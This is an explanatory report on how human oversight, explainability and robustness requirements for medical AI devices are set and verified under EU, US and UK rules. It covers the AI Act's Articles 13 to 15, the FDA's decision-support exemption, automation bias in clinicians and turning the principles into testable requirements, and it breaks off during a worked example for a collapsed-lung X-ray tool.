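# Verifying human oversight and explainability requirements for medical AI devices

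## What medical AI devices are and what it means to verify them

A medical AI device is software or equipment that has a medical purpose, contains a trained model and falls under the law on medical devices. A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. For example, developers might give it several hundred thousand chest X-rays labelled with radiologists' findings, and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match those findings well enough. Nobody writes the rule that the model ends up applying, and it is often impossible to work out afterwards.

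Such devices are already common. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, had 1,614 on its public list in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Most read images. Radiology accounted for about 81% of the 211 devices in one 2025 update, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Regulators expect these devices to be robust, to make sense to the clinicians who use them and to stay under human control. Verifying such an expectation means checking, with evidence, that the device meets a stated requirement.

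### When software counts as a medical device

In the European Union, whether software is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer says it is for. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software intended for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease, among other purposes. The "intended purpose" is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in the clinical evaluation and in sales material, so a careless advertisement can affect whether the MDR applies.

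The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of the member states, interprets these definitions in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). It adds two conditions. The software must do more than store, transmit or simply search data, and it must act for the benefit of individual patients. Invoicing and staff planning software does not qualify. The risk of harm matters only afterwards, when the rules sort devices into classes by how badly a wrong output could hurt someone.

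American law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. FDA guidance from January 2026 interprets the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse a medical image or signal, and it must use the sort of medical information that clinicians discuss with each other. It must also support the professional's judgement without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

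That last condition means explainability helps determine whether software is regulated. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses a patient's record and latest mammography report to list follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA still considers it a device because the developers do not adequately disclose the inputs, give no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and do not show which variables influenced the recommendation.

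Three kinds of product serve as running examples. The simplest is a tool that flags suspicious X-rays by highlighting an area of the image or moving the patient up the radiologist's queue. It counts as a medical device in both the US and Europe because it analyses a medical image for a diagnostic purpose.

A deterioration predictor reads vital signs and test results from the hospital record and alerts staff when a patient seems to be getting worse. The FDA gives a lot of weight to time pressure when deciding how to regulate such tools, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to be able to review the basis for an alert. A program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside the device rules, but the same program is subject to them if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

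Tools that generate free text are harder to classify. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's own findings if a professional reviews and finalises it, but it does intend to enforce them if the software also analyses the image. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients is also a device.

UpDoc, an app the FDA cleared in December 2025, belongs to this last group. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their glucose readings by voice or text and receive insulin instructions under a plan their clinician has set. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the company bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. The language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Yet The Medical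 Futurist wrote in September 2026 that no authorised device used generative AI, and MedTech Dive reported that none on the market used it "in a regulated way". These accounts may differ only on whether the conversation counts as part of the regulated function. The public record does not settle this, since the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists a "Conversation Service" but does not contain the words "language model".

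### Who is involved and what each can see

| Party | Role | Usually can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (the AI Act's "provider") | Designs, tests and sells the device | Its own data, code and test results | The inside of a model it has bought in; most of what happens on the ward |
| Notified body (EU) | Assesses devices before sale | The technical file and the answers to its questions | The device in daily use |
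| National regulator | Supervises the market; in the US, also reviews devices before sale | Manufacturers' submissions and incident reports | Routine outputs in each hospital |
| Hospital (the AI Act's "deployer") | Buys, installs and monitors the device | Instructions, local logs, its own patients' outcomes | Training data and most of the test evidence |
| Clinician | Accepts or overrides the output | The output, any explanation on screen, the patient | How often the device errs on patients like this one |
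| Patient | Bears the result | What the clinician passes on; public summaries | Often, that a model played any part |

The technical file gives the most detailed view of the device after the manufacturer's own. According to Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, the file covers the software's architecture, data processing and risk management under the MDR, and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adds performance test results and data practices. A hospital gets instructions for use, which should cover the device's features, limitations and operating logic. The public gets less information. When the FDA updates its list, it publishes summaries of safety and effectiveness but, as Carey reported, leaves out most of what the manufacturers submitted.

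Even the manufacturer lacks some information about its device if it builds on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists "foundation model device master files" among the discussion paper's topics. A master file is a set of documents that a supplier submits so the regulator can consult details the supplier keeps from its customers. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorise the model for any device use. The device's manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, which could be difficult for a company that cannot inspect the main component.

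Relative to their responsibility, clinicians have the least insight into the model. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that when clinicians delegate expertise to algorithms they cannot verify, it becomes unclear whether they or the developers are responsible for the result. Unlike everyone else in the table except the patient, clinicians have the advantage of being in the room, and human oversight depends on their being there.

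### Terms that the requirements use

Much of the vocabulary comes from seven non-binding ethical principles that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* on ai-act-law.eu lists them, including transparency, technical robustness and safety, and human agency and oversight.

The British regulator, the MHRA, and its American and Canadian counterparts defined transparency in the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* as the degree to which relevant audiences clearly receive appropriate information on a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic". The phrase "when available" allows for cases where nobody can supply the logic. If the instructions for an X-ray tool state that its developers tested it only on adults, staff on a children's ward know not to rely on it.

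An explanation accounts only for why the device gave one particular output. For example, an alert that a patient is deteriorating might come with a note that a rising breathing rate and falling blood pressure contributed most to it. A doctor may find such a note plausible even if it misdescribes what the model used. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model used.

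Human oversight is people's ability to understand, monitor, disregard, override or stop the device while it is in use. For example, a nurse receives an alert, goes to the bed, finds that a sensor has slipped off the patient's finger, and dismisses the alert. She can do this because she knows what the alert was based on, has time to check it, and has the authority to overrule it.

The AI Act's preamble (*Recital 75*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) describes robustness as resilience against harmful behaviour that may come from the system's own limitations or from its environment, such as errors, faults and unexpected situations. For example, a robust X-ray tool trained on images of standing patients would either still perform acceptably on a blurred image of a patient lying in bed or signal that the image is unsuitable.

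Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The FDA's guidance distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the device didn't prompt them. A radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a harmless blood vessel as a nodule because the software circled it, and an error of omission by overlooking a fracture because the software circled nothing. In a less noticeable case, called "false confirmation", the device's output matches the clinician's own wrong first impression. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that this affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

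### Counting a device's errors

Three numbers appear in nearly every claim about accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs an X-ray tool on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease it is meant to detect.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease, here 5%.

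The share of a device's flags that are correct depends on the prevalence of the disease, which varies between hospitals. In the table, only 45 of 140 flags are correct, about 32%. If the same tool were used in a screening clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed at 90%, 1,000 patients would produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about 8% of flags would be correct. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, because a different clinic may see milder cases or use different equipment.

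The bottom row of outputs matters more for oversight. Of the 860 patients without a flag, 5 are ill, or one in 172. A radiologist who reads 50 unflagged images a day would meet a case the device missed every three or four working days, or about every eighteen working days in the screening clinic. Because most days bring no such case, the radiologist learns to assume that an unflagged image is safe. An assessor who watches for a single afternoon will probably see no misses, and so can't tell whether the radiologist catches them.

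Tools that predict patient deterioration usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Lowering that threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. These measures can't be applied to tools that produce free text until someone decides what counts as an error. An omitted allergy surely does, but a true sentence with misleading emphasis is harder to score. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested a "competency assessment" for generative devices, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The idea is loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. The paper is a request for comment, so the method is not settled.

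### Verification, validation and the limits of inspection

Engineers use "verification" more narrowly than regulators do in everyday language. To engineers, verification means checking that a product meets its specification, while validation means checking that it serves its purpose when its intended users use it.

UpDoc's plan for future changes, which the FDA authorised along with the app, covers both verification and validation. For verification, the company must run automated tests on single components, on components working together and on existing functions after a change, and every test must pass. Glucose readings from another source must match manually entered values exactly. For validation, subject experts review the clinical content, and people try out the changed software in evaluations scaled to the risk. A study with patients is needed to find out whether a worried patient understands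 the instruction on the screen, since this can't be checked as simply right or wrong like a unit conversion.

A device can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a sepsis alarm might be required to sound within a minute of an abnormal result. Engineers confirm on a test bench that it does, but on the ward it sounds forty times a shift, and the nurses learn to silence it without looking. From here on, "verification" covers both senses unless the narrower one is specified.

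Human oversight is mostly a matter of validation, which is the central difficulty. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do under the AI Act. One item is to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An assessor can test this by pressing the button. Another item is to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Inspecting the device cannot show whether a doctor ten hours into a night shift will notice that the software missed a collapsed lung. To test that, someone has to show doctors wrong outputs under realistic conditions and count how many they catch.

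In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical studies as ways to test human oversight. A checklist is cheap to complete, and an auditor can tick "the overseer has received adequate training" in a minute, but the tick may be weak evidence that oversight works. An empirical study measures directly whether oversight works, but it needs specialists, its results may not carry over from one setting to another, and it may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff. Langer et al. warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, since people can justify almost any design in hindsight.

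As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding a study where the checklist gives no clear result. This seems to rely too much on checklists, because questions about training or awareness rarely get unclear answers. A hospital can tick the box once it has held the session and everyone has signed, regardless of how well staff oversee the device during a night shift. The harm that a missed error could do seems a better basis for deciding when to require a study, and Article 14 already requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the device's risks, autonomy and context of use.

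## What the rules require in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom

Of the three, only the European Union has a written legal duty to design medical AI so that people can oversee it. The duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and EU legislators are debating a reform that could remove it before then. In the United States, whether device law applies to software depends partly on whether clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations. The United Kingdom has recommendations from an advisory commission, but no human oversight rule written for medical AI.

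### How a device becomes high-risk under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the 2026 amendments marked. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must assess before sale under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I.

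The MDR is one of the laws in Annex I, so whether a device is high-risk usually depends on its MDR class. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, while notified bodies assess classes IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The X-ray tool and the deterioration predictor are therefore high-risk. A class I program that needs no notified body is not high-risk by this route, even if it contains a trained model.

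The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health. The change affects AI inside a larger machine, such as a feature that plans the day's appointments on an MRI scanner, but not standalone diagnostic software, which is itself the product.

A high-risk device goes through a single approval process. The manufacturer follows the MDR procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it, using one technical file. Article 9 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, so they can't run a study and then decide what result is good enough.

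### Article 13: information and interpretable output

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also lists what the instructions for use must contain. For a medical device, the most important items are:

- the intended purpose, and the accuracy and robustness that the hospital can expect
- known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks, including foreseeable misuse
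- performance for particular groups of patients, "when appropriate"
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output
- changes to the device that the manufacturer planned in advance and included in the original assessment

Article 13 requires less than its common description as an explainability requirement suggests. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a device with no such ability can still comply if the hospital can interpret its output in some other way. For example, a deterioration score may need only a clear definition, such as the probability of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and figures showing how often patients with each score were transferred. The article also does not require an explanation to be faithful. A manufacturer that adds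 a misleading heat map to its X-ray tool would be more likely to breach the general requirement for "correct" information than any rule about explanations.

The information goes to the deployer, so the article gives patients nothing directly. The article also depends on the manufacturer having the information, which is doubtful if the device runs on another company's model. Article 25 therefore requires the supplier and the manufacturer to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and help that the manufacturer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Article 25 does not give hospitals a right to see the agreement.

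### Article 14: the five abilities of the overseer

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the device must enable its overseers to do.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a deterioration predictor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A nurse knows that the tool is less reliable just after surgery, and can see that the feed of blood results has stopped |
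| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | She still checks a patient who looks unwell but has no alert |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 7 is a rank on the manufacturer's scale and does not mean a 70% risk |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She dismisses an alert, or a consultant turns alerts off for a patient receiving end-of-life care |
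| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The ward switches the tool off, and every screen shows that no alerts will appear |

Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, as well as to reject individual outputs. If an X-ray tool reorders the radiologist's queue and the original order is no longer available, the radiologist can disagree with the tool about any one image but cannot work without it. The Act leaves the manufacturer to define the "safe state" in point (e). Stopping an insulin-dosing app is not obviously safe for a patient who needs a dose that evening, so the manufacturer has to decide what should replace the app's advice.

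The wording gives manufacturers some discretion. They must provide the device so that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A good manual and a well-designed screen could arguably satisfy this, whatever clinicians then do. A manufacturer might cover point (b) with a warning that users tend to over-rely on AI, although a doctor can be aware of this tendency and still over-rely on the device.

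The rest of Article 14 makes that reading hard to defend. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and under paragraph 2 oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If clinicians with a perfect manual still accept most of the device's errors, their oversight does little to reduce risk. The broader reading therefore seems better, and it would require the manufacturer of a dangerous device to have evidence about clinicians' behaviour. But no authority has yet had to apply Article 14 to a medical device, so a notified body could reasonably take the narrower view.

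Under paragraph 3, the manufacturer builds some measures into the device, such as the override control, and the hospital carries out others, such as having a second doctor read every image that the tool marks as normal. The manufacturer must identify both kinds before it sells the device. Article 26, which sets the deployer's duties, covers whether the hospital then carries out its measures. The five abilities are too general to test directly, so the next step is to turn them into test items.

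### Article 15: accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life but gives no figures. The manufacturer chooses the metrics, declares the accuracy levels in the instructions and defends its choices to the notified body. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article does not require it to set a minimum.

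The EU AI Act also covers recruitment software and border control, so it would be hard for it to set much more specific performance requirements for medical devices. A sensitivity of 90% might be excellent for one disease and unacceptable for another. Without a fixed threshold, however, two notified bodies could judge the same figure differently and both be within the law.

The article also requires systems to be robust, meaning "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its manufacturer must eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a deterioration predictor might raise an alert that leads staff to treat a patient early, and the patient recovers. The hospital record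 then shows worrying vital signs followed by no deterioration. If the tool is trained on that record, it may learn to classify such signs as harmless, and so become less accurate because its earlier alert worked.

The cybersecurity paragraph lists attacks specific to trained models, such as tampering with the training data or slightly altering an input so that the model makes a mistake.

### What the MDR lacks on oversight

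Until August 2028, a new medical AI device must satisfy the MDR but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The MDR already has counterparts to much of the AI Act's Article 15. Its annex of safety requirements requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and development to include risk management, verification and validation. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, taking account of users' knowledge, training and working environment. Devices that monitor a patient's clinical parameters must have suitable alarms.

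None of this amounts to human oversight in the sense of Article 14. The MDR does not mention automation bias, and it has no general requirement that a clinician be able to override an output or understand how to interpret it. Its provisions on use error come closest, but usability engineers traditionally look for misread displays and wrong button presses. They may miss the error of a doctor who accepts a false flag on an X-ray, because the doctor has read the display correctly and followed the workflow as designed.

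A notified body could still treat over-reliance as a foreseeable hazard under the MDR's risk management rules, and a thorough one probably would. But a manufacturer that disagreed could point out that no clause of the MDR requires a study of whether clinicians catch the device's mistakes.

### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. On its face, this right covers a patient whom a hospital sent home because a program rated their risk as low.

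Most patients affected by decisions based on medical AI devices do not have the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It does not cover medical devices that are high-risk only through Annex I. The 2026 amendments did not change the article.

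Some devices are on both lists. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and a triage program can also be a medical device. A patient ranked as non-urgent by such a program could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, but a patient whose cancer was missed by an X-ray tool could not. This difference is hard to justify in principle.

Data protection law may help patients in a few cases. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions made solely by automated means, but a decision involving a clinician would not normally qualify. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient might try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors approve nearly every output without checking it, although it is uncertain whether a court would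 extend the ruling to medicine.

### When the duties begin and which devices escape them

The high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. The regulation does not specify which date governs an emergency triage program that is both a medical device and an Annex III system, so its manufacturer would be wise to plan for the earlier one.

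| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining AI Act and product-law procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts limiting duplicate duties |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for MDR notified bodies that assess AI devices to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to new medical AI devices |
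| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Article 4 already requires manufacturers and hospitals to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and under the amended article nobody has to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. A hospital can therefore comply without knowing whether the night staff understand the deterioration score.

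Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to devices already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The exemption covers the type and model, so a manufacturer that has lawfully sold a single unit by then can keep selling identical units without further certification. A hospital could therefore buy an X-ray tool in 2029 that nobody has assessed against Article 14.

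This gives manufacturers a reason to launch before August 2028 and change little afterwards. That may be harmless for a device that works well, but it could discourage a manufacturer from retraining a model that performs badly on some patients, because a significant change in design would make the full requirements apply. The regulation doesn't say how much retraining counts as significant.

The exemption is limited for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case". It is unclear from the provision whether this deadline applies to public hospitals, which matters in countries where the state runs most hospitals.

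Another change requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where manufacturers may disregard parts of the AI Act that overlap with duties in product law. Delegated acts are a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but only where product law provides equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall.

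Risk management and quality management are obvious candidates, because the MDR already regulates both in detail. Article 14 is a poor candidate because it has no real counterpart in the MDR, so the Commission would struggle to show that device law protects patients equally well. Hospitals' duties under Article 26 are outside the range.

### The proposal to take devices out of most of the AI Act

A separate reform could make much of this timetable irrelevant. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests (COM(2025) 1023). The European Parliament (2025) describes the proposal's aim as reducing the regulatory burden on manufacturers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

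It would do so by moving the two device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of its provisions apply to those in Section B, and Articles 13, 14 and 15 are not among them. For Section B products, the Act leaves it to legislators or the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the product law itself.

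MedTech Europe, the trade association for device manufacturers, supports this approach. In its reaction to the Omnibus deal, MedTech Europe (2026) called for AI requirements to sit within the device regulations, which it said would avoid overlapping obligations and keep standards high. In the earlier *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it defended Parliament's position in the negotiations, arguing that human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging would all remain, and that the specialised notified bodies that already assess devices should check them.

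The point about notified bodies is sensible, but the Omnibus has already dealt with most of it. The MDR notified body will check the AI requirements within the MDR procedure even if devices stay in Section A, and the delegated acts are meant to remove true duplicates. Beyond this, the proposal would change where the requirements are written down and how firmly they bind.

Opponents include Health Action International, a non-profit that works on medicines policy, and the TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organisations, warned in December 2026 that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Testing companies earn money from independent checks and manufacturers save money by avoiding them, so neither side's position is strong evidence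 on its own.

If the reform put some diagnostic software in a class that doesn't require assessment by a notified body, that software would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), regardless of which section of Annex I lists the MDR.

When the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, it also required the Commission to add equivalents of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A similar obligation with a date in the device reform could preserve the substance of Article 14 when devices are moved. If the reform only allowed the Commission to act, the MDR's gap on oversight might remain for years.

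Even the machinery model would drop the hospital's duty to assign somebody competent to oversee the system. The list of provisions to be carried over covers the system requirements, such as an override button, and several of the manufacturer's duties, but it omits Article 26, which contains that duty. Factories may manage without it, but oversight in medicine depends on staffing, training and working conditions that only the hospital controls, and the MDR is addressed mainly to manufacturers.

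Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* also reported that the committee had adopted its position. The TÜV-Verband complained about AI Act exemptions on the day of the vote. These reports and the complaint suggest that the transfer of AI devices survived in some form.

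The full Parliament had not voted by 5 December 2026, and the reform also needs the agreement of the member states. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomes progress in the member states' position but warns again about safety gaps from fewer independent checks. A manufacturer planning a launch in 2028 has to prepare for Article 14 without knowing whether it will apply. Clinicians could miss the device's errors under either law, so a study of that risk is unlikely to be wasted.

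### The American exemption for software that a clinician can review

American law addresses the same concern through the exemption for decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The last of the exemption's four conditions is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

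EU regulation requires manufacturers to make high-risk devices interpretable. In the US, a developer whose software meets the other three conditions can avoid device regulation by making the software's reasoning open to review. The US approach has the advantage of rewarding clear explanations, but the FDA does not examine the software before sale, so it does not check whether the explanation is accurate or whether clinicians read it.

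The FDA's guidance recommends that reviewable software state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. The software should also explain in plain language how its algorithm works and what data and studies support it, and should point out missing or unusual information about the patient at hand. These recommendations concern what the professional could review, and the statute concerns what the software is intended for. A program could therefore meet the statute's condition even if busy doctors accept its advice without opening the explanation.

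Image-analysing or patient-facing software cannot qualify for the exemption, however clear its explanations are. Because most devices on the FDA's list are for radiology, the review condition matters mainly for tools that work from patient records.

The January 2026 guidance replaced a version from 2022 and made two changes that affect oversight. One concerns software that gives a single specific recommendation. The 2022 version treated such software as directing the clinician, so the software failed the condition that it should only support judgement. This gave developers an incentive to present a list of options even when only one made sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

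This change probably removes little protection in clear cases, because a list with only one sensible option was never much of a safeguard. In less clear cases, the developer is the first to judge whether a reasonable alternative exists, and a clinician who sees only one recommendation may not think to look for another.

The other change is that the FDA now considers urgent decisions and automation bias under the review condition. In 2022 it considered both when asking whether software directed the clinician. A deterioration predictor that warns of an imminent crisis is a device under either version, but the new reasoning is more useful for verification because it accounts for the time that review takes, and a developer cannot make up for a lack of time with a better explanation.

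Software that fails any of the conditions is regulated as an ordinary device, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. American law has no list comparable to Article 14 of what a human overseer must be able to do. The FDA judges a device's overall safety and effectiveness, and its separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices describes the evidence it would like manufacturers to submit.

### The British recommendations

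The 2002 regulations that govern medical devices in Great Britain derive from EU directives older than the MDR and do not specifically require human oversight of AI. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a replacement framework. The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

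The commission's main proposal is staged authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would receive fuller authorisation only after it proves safe and performs well in practice. According to HTN, a health technology news site, early use could be through partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

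A supervised first stage could be a better way to check human oversight than a single decision before sale, when reviewers cannot yet observe the device on an ordinary ward. It would let them count how often clinicians catch the device's errors under real working conditions. But hospitals chosen for their readiness are likely to have better training and more staff than average, so their results may overstate how well oversight will work elsewhere.

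The Commission also recommends continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use, a public way to look up safety information about particular devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. According to HTN, the Commission also wants more regular performance reports and a mechanism for authorising planned changes in advance.

The MHRA's announcement is less specific about human oversight. It describes "meaningful human oversight" as a condition of public support for AI in healthcare. The Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants ranked accuracy as their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. Public support for oversight is a good reason to write a requirement, but it does not determine what the requirement should say or how to test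 it.

The Commission is an advisory body without statutory powers, so its recommendations are not law. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that a cross-government response will follow separately. Until ministers change the regulations, a manufacturer in Great Britain has no legal duty to put its device through a supervised first stage.

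## Writing requirements that can be tested

A requirement is testable if two assessors who see the same evidence would reach the same verdict. "The clinician remains in control" is not testable, because one assessor might accept a stop button as proof while another would want to watch doctors use it. The five abilities in Article 14 have the same problem, as do the principles behind them.

### How the principles became more specific

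The European Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 that listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The guidelines distinguished three arrangements: a person can intervene in every decision (human in the loop), monitor the system and step in (human on the loop), or decide whether, when and how to use it (human in command). Designers could now choose an arrangement and record it, but they had no way to judge whether the person in the loop was effective.

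In 2020 the group added a self-assessment list for developers (ALTAI). Its questions include whether the overseers have had training, whether there is a procedure for stopping the system safely, and whether the developer has taken steps against over-reliance. These questions are much more concrete than the principle, but developers assess their own answers.

The World Health Organization applied similar ideas to medicine in its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health. One of the guidance's six principles is that people should stay in control of medical decisions. The guidance also proposed a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians evaluate a system during development and after release. The proposal specified who should take part and roughly when, but not how they should evaluate the system.

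FUTURE-AI comes closer to a test plan. It is a guideline for healthcare AI that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on and published in *The BMJ* in 2025. Its 30 recommendations fall under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. It recommends that developers define how clinicians will oversee the tool, evaluate it with independent users and check its explanations with the people who will read them. FUTURE-AI therefore specifies what kinds of study to run, but not what result would count as a failure.

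*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) attaches specific checks to each of the AI Act's duties. It calls a check a "control" if it examines processes, documents or safeguards, and a "test" if it measures how the system behaves. Five of the seven robustness checks are tests, but all seven human oversight checks are controls. The oversight checks include confirming that an operator can take over, keeping tamper-evident logs and letting users switch AI functions off.

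None of the seven mentions automation bias. One covers whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which an assessor probably could not determine without measuring something. The mapping covers all sectors and deliberately leaves out medical-device standards, so a manufacturer would have to add the clinical part anyway.

### One requirement from principle to evidence

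Suppose a manufacturer is developing software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments. The software outlines the suspicious area and moves the patient up the reading queue, and a doctor still reads every image. The manufacturer works through seven steps: principle, legal duty, hazard, design requirement, acceptance criterion, test and evidence. The device and its figures are invented.

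Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act, on over-reliance, is the legal duty that corresponds to the principle of human oversight. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) points out that Article 8(1) requires compliance to take account of the system's intended purpose. The manufacturer's requirement should therefore address over-reliance by emergency doctors looking for collapsed lungs, rather than by AI users in general.

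It helps to describe a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, as a sequence of events. Here the tool misses a collapsed lung, and a tired doctor takes the missing outline as reassurance and sends the patient home. Air may keep collecting around the lung until it presses on the heart, which can be fatal. A false flag is a separate hazard, since it could lead to a needless chest drain. It needs its own requirement, because a measure that reduces one hazard can make the other worse.

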